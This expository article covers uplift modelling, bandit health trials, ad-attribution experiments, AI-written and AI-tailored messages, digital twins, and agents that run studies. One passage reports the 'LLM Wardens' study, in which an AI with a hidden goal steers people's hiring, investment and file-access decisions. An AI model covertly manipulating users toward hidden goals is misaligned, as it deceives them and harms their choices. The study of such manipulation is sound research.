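Health researchers have used phones to run micro-randomized trials, which randomize treatments to the same person many times. One of the best known tested HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. Up to five times a day for six weeks, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion to each of 44 adults. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The probability of sending a suggestion did not depend on earlier results, so the trial did not use a bandit.

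*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that, averaged over the study, a suggestion added 35 steps to a mean of 253, or 14% (p = 0.06). A suggestion added 167 steps, or 66%, at the start of the study, and the effect then wore off. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps on average, while suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect.

A bandit in this app would have learned in the first week that suggestions work very well, and would have kept sending them as they stopped working. Each suggestion changes how people respond to the next one, as with the phone company's texts. An algorithm can allow for this if its data include how many suggestions each person has had lately.

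*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm behind Oralytics, a toothbrushing program for patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each of the 79 participants got an app and an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. It estimated a prompt's benefit with a linear formula based on the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The chance of sending a prompt rose with the estimated probability that it would help. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated the formula with data from all participants.

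The researchers used one formula for all participants because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn a separate formula for each. After the trial, they built a simulation from its data and compared the two approaches. Separate formulas did no better in the simulation, with an average brushing score of 69.4, against 69.7 for the shared formula.

They also checked whether the algorithm's apparent findings could be due to chance. Late in the trial, it appeared to have learned that morning prompts helped people who brushed badly, had already had several prompts and had not opened the app. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no benefit for such people, and the algorithm often reached the same conclusion, so the finding was probably due to chance. Two other findings passed the check. Prompts helped in the evening when people had brushed badly and had few recent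 prompts, and they did not help in the morning when people already brushed well and used the app. The researchers left the question of whether the program improved brushing overall to a later analysis.

Many of the prompts also came too late. The app relied throughout on the usual brushing times that participants had reported. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that when a prompt and a brushing session fell in the same half-day, the person had already brushed in 47.6% of cases. These prompts could not affect that session, so they diluted any effect the trial could measure.

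In a follow-up trial, the system now predicts each person's brushing time from recent behavior and sends the prompt somewhat earlier, with a larger margin for people with irregular habits. Among the first 20 participants, 59% of the scheduled times fell within three hours before a brushing session, compared with 49% of the times participants had reported themselves. The new method did worse within one hour, at 19% against 26%, although that difference could be due to chance. These figures show better timing, but the trial has not yet reported the effect on brushing.

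*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists what went wrong in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a similar trial aimed at cannabis use. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and early in the trial some participants received blank schedules. In MiWaves, staff removed several fraudulent participants without telling the algorithm, which then gave one person the treatment meant for another. The teams had prepared for crashes. Each Oralytics phone stored a schedule for the rest of the 70 days, and if the software could not build a new schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. This is a poor policy, but the data remain usable because the probability is known.

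Unlike these trials, DIAMANTE compared a bandit with randomly chosen messages, in a 24-week trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. A control group got one message a week about their mood. A second group also got daily messages about walking, chosen at random. For a third group, a Thompson-sampling algorithm chose the type of message and the time of day. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, report a large advantage for the algorithm.

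| Group | Daily steps before | Increase | Daily steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly message only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Messages chosen by the algorithm | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |

The last column makes the result less impressive, because the algorithm's group started with the fewest steps and ended only 46 steps a day ahead of the group that got random messages. Some of its gain may be a return to normal after a low start. The researchers had planned for 276 people but analyzed 168, leaving out those with fewer than 28 days of data. The algorithm also skipped the motivational message on only 9% of days, compared with 24% in the random group, so its participants got more messages as well as different ones.

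Other trials of tailored prompts have had mixed results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review, pooled four randomized trials and estimated a gain of 534 steps a day, with an interval from −79 to 1,147. Of seven micro-randomized trials that measured steps soon after a prompt, four found an increase and three found no change. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a trial of more than 200 cardiac rehabilitation patients. Messages tailored to the weather and time of day did not significantly increase their physical activity, though three months into the study they could walk farther in six minutes.

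### Recommendations and marketing at scale

Technology companies have far more data than these trials. Two papers from August 2026 describe systems at Spotify and LinkedIn that choose what to show people based on its incremental effect, or uplift.

Spotify recommends music and podcasts on its home screen, and routinely withholds recommendations from a small random share of cases. The company's model already predicted whether someone would play an album after seeing it recommended. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used data from these cases to add a prediction of whether the person would play it without the recommendation.

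The researchers showed a recommendation only if the predicted probability of a play with it was above one cutoff and the predicted probability of a play without it was below another. Subtracting the second probability from the first, as a T-learner does, would have been wrong because the two are for different outcomes. Spotify credits a recommendation with a play only if the play follows within minutes or hours, but it allows two days for people who did not see the recommendation to find the album themselves.

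This rule can make mistakes that an uplift model would avoid. Suppose it recommends an album only to people whose chance of playing it is at least 25% with the recommendation and at most 30% without it. Someone whose chance rises from 10% to 30% sees the recommendation, while someone whose chance rises from 40% to 90% does not, although the second effect is more than twice as large.

In a two-week test on millions of users, the second cutoff reduced the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, with an interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. If all recommendations had been equally useful, a 7% cut would have reduced listening by far more, so the rule removed some that had little effect. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that the other 93% or so were already incremental. That doesn't follow, because they chose the cutoffs to remove a target share of recommendations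 without reducing listening, and a stricter cutoff would have removed more. Many of the remaining recommendations may also have led to no play.

LinkedIn's system for choosing marketing for the company's own products in members' feeds is closer to a full bandit. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates each member's chance of buying each product with and without marketing. Thompson sampling then draws a plausible uplift for each member and product instead of using the best estimate. An optimization program assigns marketing, or none, to tens of millions of members at a time to maximize the total sampled uplift within the budget and the limits on how often members see marketing.

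An early live test was misleading because the new system withheld marketing from many members. It delivered less marketing than the old system, which made its total sales look worse even if its choices were better. For the main test, the researchers kept the new system's spending and number of advertisements within the old system's usual range. They also found that when an audience is defined by something that changes, such as "active members", people move between the groups during a test. An agentic software tool therefore made hundreds of matched copies of the campaigns and fixed each audience in advance.

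In an eight-week test that split members evenly at random, the new system raised LinkedIn's measure of long-term value by 7.2% over the old system, which targeted people by their predicted response. The 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 14.1%, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. Because the test compared two whole systems, it can't show how much of the gain came from the uplift model, the random draws or the optimization.

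The researchers studied the random draws separately in a simulation with a public dataset of product recommendations. They deliberately gave the model too little data on some treatments, so that its early estimates were poor, and ran it for 200 rounds. The version with Thompson sampling earned less at first than the version without it, but overtook it after about 50 updates. A company that stopped after 20 rounds would have concluded that exploration was a waste of money.

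Even at a very large company, uplift can be too small for these methods. EBay shows short notes on its product pages, such as how many people have bought an item. Mandelbrod, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal signals assignment for eBay View Item page*, report that replacing one note with another changes the rate of purchases or similar actions by about one in 10,000, so they needed on the order of 100 million records to train and test a model. They tried several uplift methods without success, but two simpler methods worked. One calculated how often people acted after seeing each note, separately for each set of notes that a page could show. The other trained an ordinary classifier to predict which note had been on the page, given the item and the fact that someone had acted. In a live test, the classifier raised the number of items added to carts by 0.36%.

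### Credit for sales that would have happened anyway

LinkedIn and Spotify could estimate uplift because they withheld treatments at random. Most advertisers see only the platform's report, which credits a sale to an advertisement if the buyer recently saw or clicked on it. This method, called *attribution*, has the same flaw as counting redeemed coupons, because it includes sales that would have happened anyway.

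*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users that TikTok's attribution system credited to the company's paid advertising with the number that randomized experiments showed the advertising had brought in. For the two channels in two markets where the paper gives figures, the system overcounted by between 179% and 334%, which means that between 64% and 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway.

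TikTok can't run experiments on every channel every day, so the researchers use the experiments it does run to correct the daily attribution figures. A regression fitted to past experiments estimates the true number of extra users on days without one, using the season, the amount of advertising and signs of how fast the service is growing by itself. The researchers tested the system on 18 rounds of experiments, always predicting later results from earlier ones, and its error was 91% lower than that of the raw attribution figures.

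After TikTok used the corrected figures to move money between channels, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. This change had no control group, so other changes at the time may have contributed. The corrected figures are less well supported for individual campaigns than for whole channels, because the system splits each channel's total between its campaigns by a rule, without experimental evidence about each one.

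An alternative to running experiments is to adjust the records for differences between people who saw an advertisement and people who did not. Facebook should be a good place to try this because it records so much about its users. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested the approach in *Close Enough?*, using 663 large advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020 and more than 5,000 facts about each user. Moakler works at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

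For each experiment they excluded the control group and analyzed only people the campaign could have reached, about three quarters of whom had seen the advertisement. They tried to recover the experimental result from these people's data in two ways. Matching sorted users into 100 groups by their predicted chance of seeing the advertisement and, within each group, compared those who saw it with those who didn't. Double machine learning combined predictions of who would see the advertisement with predictions of who would buy, much as the DR-learner does. The table shows the median *lift*, the number of extra actions as a percentage of the number the same people would have taken without the advertisement.

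| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method overstated the median effect almost fivefold, so an advertiser who relied on it would spend far too much. The method's estimates differed significantly from the experimental ones in about three quarters of all comparisons.

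Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show an advertisement, and the result depends partly on its prediction of how the user will respond, so people who see an advertisement for shoes are already more likely to buy shoes. To correct for this selection, an analyst would need to know what went into each auction, but platforms rarely store that information because there are billions of auctions a day. The estimates were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, because the latter are more likely to buy without seeing an advertisement.

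The 663 experiments came from advertisers who chose to run them, so the lifts may not be typical of advertisers. This matters less for comparing methods, since all of them were tested on the same campaigns.

### Meta's experiments and automated campaigns

Meta offers advertisers two kinds of randomized test, which measure different things. One, the *Lift test*, has a control group. Users in both groups go through the same auctions, but when the campaign's ad wins a place in front of a control user, Meta removes it at the last moment and shows the next best ad. Because delivery works the same way for both groups up to that point, the difference in their purchases is the effect of the campaign on the people it would reach.

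An *A/B test* compares two or more campaigns without a control group. Meta assigns users to a campaign at random, but its delivery system then selects which of them see the advertisement. Suppose two advertisements are equally persuasive, with 4% of women and 2% of men buying after seeing either one. If the system shows the first to an audience that is 80% women and the second to one that is 80% men, 3.6% of the first audience will buy, compared with 2.4% of the second. The advertiser might wrongly conclude that the first advertisement is more persuasive and redesign the others to look like it.

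Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common this is. Most of the researchers work for Meta, at least part-time, and they had access to its records of 181,890 A/B tests and 3,204 Lift tests. They compared the groups in each test on age, sex, activity and the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarize a user for advertising. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences between groups exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, compared with 0.16% in the Lift tests.

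Burtch and colleagues argue that this is intentional and useful, because an advertiser who will run one of the two campaigns through the same delivery system wants to know how the advertisement and its audience perform together. That is reasonable, but the A/B test counts only sales that Meta attributes to the advertisements, so a campaign can win by finding people who were going to buy anyway.

Advertisers can reduce the differences in audience by giving both campaigns the same goal, target group, budget and bidding method, and by choosing the ad placements themselves. Very few do, and only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these conditions. A search over two years found 17 more. The researchers found no imbalance in either set, though 20 tests are too few to rule out a small one.

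In Meta's automated campaigns, sold as Advantage+, Meta's software makes choices such as the audience, the placement and the division of the budget. This may well increase sales, but it gives the delivery system more ways to send two advertisements to different people, so an A/B test between automated campaigns is even less informative about the advertisements themselves.

Advertisers can also switch on a setting called *incremental attribution*. Under the usual settings, Meta credits an advertisement with any purchase made within a fixed time after a click or a view, and shows advertisements to people who are likely to make such purchases. Under the incremental setting, a model estimates whether the advertisement caused the purchase, and Meta favors showing advertisements to people it expects to buy because of them. In the shop example, the usual settings would target group A and the incremental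 setting would target group B.

The idea is sound, but the incremental sales in the advertiser's report are a prediction by Meta's model. Gordon and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with such predictions unless experiments anchor them, as they do at TikTok. Meta runs enough Lift tests to anchor its predictions, but an advertiser can't tell from the report how well the model fits its own customers.

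A Lift test with two parts can show which setting works better, because each part has its own control group. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 on a campaign with the usual setting and $10,000 on one with the incremental setting. The first reports 1,000 attributed sales and the second 500, but the control groups show that the first caused 300 extra sales and the second 400. An extra sale then costs $33 with the usual setting and $25 with the incremental one. An A/B test that compared attributed sales would have favored the usual setting, because its campaign reported twice as many.

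## Language models as writers and forecasters of treatments

The systems at LinkedIn, Spotify and Meta choose among advertisements and recommendations that already exist. Many people have seen each one, so the systems can learn from what those people did next. The flu-shot studies worked the same way, with fixed sets of 19 and 22 messages. A language model can write a new message for every customer at almost no cost.

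Writing a different letter for every customer creates a problem for uplift models, which learn a letter's effect by comparing people who got it with people who didn't. Each letter has only one recipient to learn from, and the company sees her response only after sending the letter. The company therefore has to predict a letter's effect from its wording, or trust the writer to know what will appeal to whom.

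If a company tells a language model that a customer is 68 and careful with money, the model may write her a letter about security. This is tailoring by guesswork, based on a common belief about older people, and nobody has checked whether such a letter makes them buy more. A letter can suit its reader perfectly and still sell nothing extra. Targeting by measured uplift is harder than trusting the model, because it requires an experiment that randomly gives some of these customers the security letter, others a different letter and others none.

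### Learning from the wording of past messages

A language model can turn a text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If an analyst gives an uplift model each message's embedding along with the customer's characteristics, the model can use the results of sending "15% off sandals until Sunday" to predict the effect of "20% off boots this weekend".

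*Estimating Marketing Component Effects* points out that companies usually measure only the effect of an advertisement as a whole, although its images, claims and offers each have their own effect.

A large number of customers doesn't make up for a small number of messages. The emails in that study went to more than 1.3 million people, enough to learn a lot about how different customers respond, but there were only 34 promotions. If none of them had told a story about the product, the data couldn't have shown what a story does, however many people received the emails. A company should therefore check that a new message resembles some past ones before relying on its predicted effect.

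*Leveraging semantic similarity for experimentation with AI-generated treatments* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes a method that gives each message and each customer a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the products to predict the message's effect on that customer. Suppose a customer scores 0.8 on interest in discounts and 0.1 on interest in new products, and an email scores 3 and 1 on the same two scales. The predicted uplift is 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.5 percentage points. In practice, the algorithm learns the scales from data, and they have no names. The researchers tested the method only in numerical experiments.

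A company may also want to know what would happen if it replaced its current writer with an AI. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) treats each writer as a policy that produces certain messages with certain probabilities. For customers of a given kind, the effect of the change is

the sum over all messages z of g(z) × (Λ₁(z) − Λ₀(z)),

where g(z) is the average outcome after message z, Λ₀(z) is how often the old writer sends it, and Λ₁(z) is how often the new one does. Suppose the old writer sends discount letters 80% of the time and product stories 20% of the time, while the AI sends 40% and 60%. If 3% of customers buy after a discount letter and 5% after a story, the change is worth 3 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 points.

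The calculation is valid only under the usual conditions for estimating effects from old records. For example, the old writer must sometimes have sent messages like the new ones. A given message must also work equally well under both policies, and it wouldn't if customers grew tired of stories because the AI sent so many. Finally, the embedding must capture the difference between the two writers' messages. If it captures that a letter offers a discount but not the size of the discount, the estimated effect of going from 10% to 30% off will be zero.

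Businesses are interested in these methods too. A patent application, *Text-Based Embeddings of Treatments for Warm-Starting Uplift Models* (2025), describes a system that embeds the description of a new treatment, finds past treatments above a similarity threshold, and uses their results to choose whom to target. The application is not evidence that the system works. A research summary from MSI, *Synergizing Past Experiments for Intervention Personalization*, describes a similar approach that predicts who will respond to untested marketing from a limited set of experiments. MSI says this eliminates the need for extensive testing, but companies still need to run experiments on messages unlike any they have tried.

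### Forecasting experiments from their descriptions

A company with no past campaigns can ask a language model how large an effect to expect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested such forecasts on economics experiments. Vivalt gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running the experiments and asked the models to predict the results. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended.

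The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, could be tested only on papers released since May 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that errors on outcomes such as wages and test scores can be compared. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The table shows mean squared errors for the same 21 papers.

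| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Every effect is zero | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Part of the remaining error is chance variation in the experiments. For the questions where Vivalt could subtract it, Astra's error was 0.015, less than half the error from using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast (0.032). Astra's forecasts were also nearly the right size, with a slope of 0.86 relating predicted to actual effects. When Astra gave a wide range of plausible effects, the actual effect tended to be harder to predict. Longer plans led to better forecasts, so a company should describe its campaign in detail.

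These results are impressive, but marketing effects are often small. In a group where 2% of customers buy without a letter, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, so the median error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.7 points. A forecast that accurate would be good enough to recommend mailing the shop's group B, which has an uplift of 4 points and a break-even point of 1.67. The advertising in the Criteo data raised conversions by only 0.12 points, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is about half the median error. Forecast errors are probably smaller when effects are smaller, but an advertiser can't assume this.

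Vivalt asked the models to predict the effect directly. In another method, a model plays the participants one at a time, and researchers analyze the simulated answers as if they came from people. According to Vivalt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict the effects of experiments, mostly surveys in psychology and political science.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the main objection in its title. Simulated people can give realistic answers that still imply the wrong treatment effect, just as a T-learner can estimate the effect wrongly when its two models have small errors in opposite directions.

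Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested simulated participants on 12 classic experiments that other researchers had replicated. They used each experiment's original instructions and statistical analyses, with 10 language models and four ways of describing the participant to the model. Agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent. Simulated participants tended to split between two opposite answers where real ones clustered around one. Changing the description could greatly increase or reduce agreement, and larger models were not reliably better.

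### Digital twins

Both methods are designed mainly for group results. To choose a message for one customer, a company would need to simulate that customer. A digital twin is a language model given one person's past answers or records so that it can answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of inputs captures a whole person, so every twin is incomplete.

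An encouraging early study gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. The resulting digital twins matched people's answers to a standard survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the study measured correlation across questions for each person. Almost everyone agrees more with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy waiting in line", so a model that knows nothing about an individual can do well on that measure. A company choosing whom to contact needs to compare different people's answers to the same question.

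Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, language models that each simulate a particular person, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The 1,784 participants had previously answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, thinking skills and background, and each twin received all of its person's answers. They compared the twins with models that had less information. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale.

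| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy beyond age, income, politics and other demographic facts. They improved the correlation, but it was still weak. If answers follow a bell curve and a company uses twins with a correlation of 0.197 to pick the half of its customers who like a product most, about 56% of those it picks will be in the top half. The figure would be about 55% using demographics alone and 50% picking at random.

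Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation was 0.232. Models have improved since, and using the data better may help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the same 500 answers, is based on the view that adding more personal information isn't enough and that the model needs a summary suited to each task.

The twins' errors were systematic. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's, so a company relying on them would underestimate how much its customers differ. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. They also knew more and reasoned better than the people they modeled. On average, they found online targeting less intrusive than their human counterparts did, so a company that tested its messages on twins could overlook sleeping dogs.

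For uplift, the company also needs the difference between a person's response with a message and without it. Peng and colleagues found that twins did worse when participants saw different versions of a question, as in an experiment. In a new test of whether people tend to keep a preselected option, people did and the twins did not, though the twins showed the tendency strongly in a famous older test. The twins had probably read about the older test in training, so the new test is a better guide to how they would handle a company's new message.

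### A bank's test with 330,000 customers

JPMorgan, U.S. Bank and other banks already test products on AI-generated consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026). But *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) noted in September that little is known about how digital twins, or simulated customers, perform in real marketing.

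That month, researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School released a working paper on a field test at a bank. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the test covered about 330,000 customers in two experiments, one offering credit cards and the other offering to move customers' salary payments to the bank. The bank's existing models helped select the customers. One group got the bank's usual messages. For the other, digital twins based on account and spending records helped choose how to present the offer.

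Compared with the usual messages, the new process raised credit card conversions by 6% and salary transfers by 25%. These are relative gains, so if 1% of customers would normally have taken the card, a 6% gain would raise that share to 1.06%. The credit card result was only marginally significant, which is plausible for an effect of this size. At a 1% conversion rate, the gain would be about 1.7 times its standard error even if all 330,000 customers had been in one experiment with two equal groups.

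The test can't show what the twins contributed, because the customers in the new process also got more varied messages. Variety alone may help, since the phone company's customers grew less responsive to repeated texts, and a new approach might hold people's attention longer whether or not it suits them. The messages may also have been better written. A test with four groups could separate these explanations.

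| Group | What customers get | What the comparison with the group above shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No message | |
| 2 | The usual message | The uplift of the usual message |
| 3 | A new message written for another customer, chosen at random | The effect of new writing and more variety |
| 4 | A new message written for this customer | The effect of matching the message to the person |

Even with the fourth group, the test wouldn't show that the bank needs twins. Since 500 answers added little to 14 demographic facts, the bank should also try choosing messages from a few simple facts, such as a customer's age and balance. The working paper's first 12 authors work for Oliver Wyman, which paid for the research, so a test by someone with less at stake would be valuable. The existing test is still useful to the bank, because if the gains hold up, the whole new process beats the old one, whatever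 the reason.

### Messages tailored by AI

Several experiments have tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it has a few facts about the person it is trying to persuade, with conflicting results.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes some earlier studies. Across four studies by Matz and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than messages it had not personalized. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater roughly two thirds of the time when it had demographic facts about its opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as professional political campaigners overall, but that adapting its messages to the audience added little on average.

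Meguellati and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 400 people compared advertisements by a language model with advertisements by human experts, all written for either openness or neuroticism as a personality trait. They chose the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements that used general methods of persuasion, such as citing an authority or mentioning that a product is popular. They chose the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time.

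The two experiments can't show that AI is better at general persuasion than at tailoring. The first used only text, and the second also used images. Both compared an AI writer with a human writer, so neither shows whether a tailored advertisement beats an untailored one by the same writer. The outcome in both was which advertisement people preferred, and people may prefer an advertisement without buying the product.

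*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) makes the more useful comparison, between an AI with a profile of the person and one without. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with help from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. In some conversations the AI had the person's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. The profile did not significantly increase the AI's success in any of the four tasks.

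| Task | Change in the AI's success rate with a profile |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to hire | −18.8 points |
| Giving access to files | −0.2 points |
| Choosing an investment | +3.7 points |
| Choosing a business strategy | +20.1 points |

The average gain is 1.2 points, but the experiment was too small to estimate the effect precisely. Each participant met an AI with a hidden goal in two of the four tasks, so there were about 30 conversations with a profile and 30 without for each task. The standard error of each task's difference is therefore about 13 points. The average over all four tasks still has a standard error of about 6 points, so the data are consistent with either a gain or a loss of 10 points from tailoring.

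### Why the findings on tailoring conflict

Part of the conflict arises because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives, as the studies of political advertisements do. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of older and younger customers and two letters, one about security and one about savings. These are the shares of customers who buy after each letter.

| Customers | Security letter | Savings letter |
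|---|---|---|
| Older | 6% | 7% |
| Younger | 3% | 5% |

A language model that relies on stereotypes sends the security letter to older customers and the savings letter to younger ones, and 5.5% buy. If the shop swaps the letters, 5% buy, so an experiment that compares matched letters with mismatched ones will show that tailoring works. But if the shop sends everyone the savings letter, 6% buy, so an experiment that compares tailoring with the best single letter will show that tailoring reduces sales.

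A similar question applies to Salvi and colleagues' debates. The two-thirds figure compares an AI that had personal information with a human, so it mixes the value of the information with the model's general skill at arguing. Measuring the value of the information alone requires comparing the same model with and without it. Wachowiak and colleagues report that Hackenburg and colleagues did this with single political messages and found that demographic and political data did not make GPT-4 more persuasive. This agrees with the result of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

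A profile seemed to help in the debates but not in the single political messages, perhaps because a debate gives the AI several chances to adjust its arguments. But the conversations in Wachowiak and colleagues' study lasted 9 to 11 turns and still showed no clear gain from a profile, so the format is at most part of the explanation.

The kind of information probably matters more. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade a partner to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the partner was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its goals. o3 did very well when it could see what the partner knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

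When the partners were people, however, o3 outperformed the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues infer that it relied on rhetoric that works on people in general. If so, an untailored message from a good model is already hard to beat, and tailoring can add much only if the model knows what a particular person wants. Someone's age and personality scores reveal little about whether they would rather have free shipping or a longer guarantee. (OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and newer models may be better at asking.)

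If tailoring increases a message's effect by a fifth, detecting the increase takes 25 times as many people as detecting the effect of the untailored message. Experiments with a few hundred people will often miss a gain of that size, and those that do find one will tend to exaggerate it. The bank's test was large enough to detect smaller gains, but it changed several things at once.

A company can learn from its own customers whether tailoring is worth it. It can have a language model write a dozen quite different letters, randomly send each customer one of them or none, and train an uplift model on the results, with the letters' embeddings as inputs. The language model's predictions about which customers will like which letter are then only suggestions for what to test. In the example with two letters, the shop would find that the savings letter works better for both age groups and stop sending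 older customers the one about security.

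## AI agents that have run experiments on people

When a company tests a dozen AI-written letters in this way, people still launch the experiment, read the results and decide what to send next. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, can take over some of that work. Agents have already recruited paid participants for psychology studies, argued with strangers on a public forum and adjusted a shopping feed.

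### From hypothesis to manuscript

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that took three psychology studies from hypothesis to finished manuscript. Explore Science, the Australian company that owns the system, paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

The researchers chose the tasks. Participants took a test of how precisely they remembered something they had just seen, rotated shapes in their minds, and answered a questionnaire about how vividly they picture things. An ethics committee had approved the work, and the online experiment already existed. Within these limits, the agents chose the hypotheses, calculated how many participants they needed, wrote the analysis plan in advance, and drafted a listing on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

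A person then checked the draft and launched it, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants. The agents did the rest, including writing an average of about 7,700 lines of analysis code per study, though people chose the final version of some figures. Participants consented online, but the researchers don't report whether anyone told them that software had designed the study.

Each project took about 17 hours and $114 of computing, so the three together cost about $340. Payments to the 288 participants totaled about $4,500. Only the first project collected new data, so all three used the same participants. The agents calculated that the third study needed 566 people, but it had usable data from only 277.

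All three studies found little or nothing. People with more precise memories were not better at mental rotation, people with vivid imaginations were not more influenced by what they had just seen, and memory precision hardly predicted spatial reasoning. In the first study, only two of the five predictions that the agents had registered in advance were even partly supported. Wehr and colleagues take this as a sign that the system doesn't bias results toward its own expectations. That is reasonable, but null results can't show that the agents would have found a real effect, especially with half the planned sample.

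Expert reviewers praised the writing, the data checks and most of the statistics. They also found that one manuscript gave different participant numbers in different sections, and that another did not make clear whether the cutoff was the registered 70% or the 65% the agents had applied. Such a mistake could matter in a commercial test, where a small change in whose data are included can change the result from a loss to a gain.

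The studies didn't estimate uplift. They measured how people's abilities go together, with no treatment meant to change anyone's behavior.

### Choosing the next question

The agents in those studies ran only one experiment, but Auto-Psych, a system from Stanford, uses each experiment to plan the next. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tried it on three classic topics in psychology. For each topic, they gave Auto-Psych several published theories, each written as a program that predicts people's answers.

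The software first looks for questions on which the theories disagree. It scores a set of questions by its *expected information gain*,

H(M) − E[H(M | answers)],

where H(M) measures the current uncertainty about which theory is right, in bits, and the second term is the average uncertainty that will remain after people answer.

Suppose there are two theories, each with a 50% chance of being right. If both predict that 70% of people will choose the left-hand option, one person's choice gives no information about which is right. If one predicts 60% and the other 40%, one choice gives 0.03 bits of information. If they predict 90% and 10%, one choice makes one theory 90% likely and gives 0.53 bits, about 18 times as much. For a similar reason, an experiment needs fewer participants if it concentrates on the customers whose best treatment is most uncertain.

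Auto-Psych posts the chosen questions on Prolific, collects the answers and fits every theory to them. One agent looks for patterns in the answers that the best theory fails to predict, and others write new theories to explain them. The best theories go into the next experiment. Each topic had three runs of three experiments each.

In one topic, people saw two sequences of coin flips and picked the one that looked more random. Across nine experiments, 359 people gave 23,104 answers, and each earned $1.40 for about five and a half minutes. All three runs ended with a theory that fit the answers better than the four published theories they had started from. The best one was more complicated, with 17 parameters for the whole group and 6 more for each participant, while none of the published theories had more than 7. The researchers scored these theories on the same answers the agents had used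 to develop them, which is weaker evidence than a test on new people.

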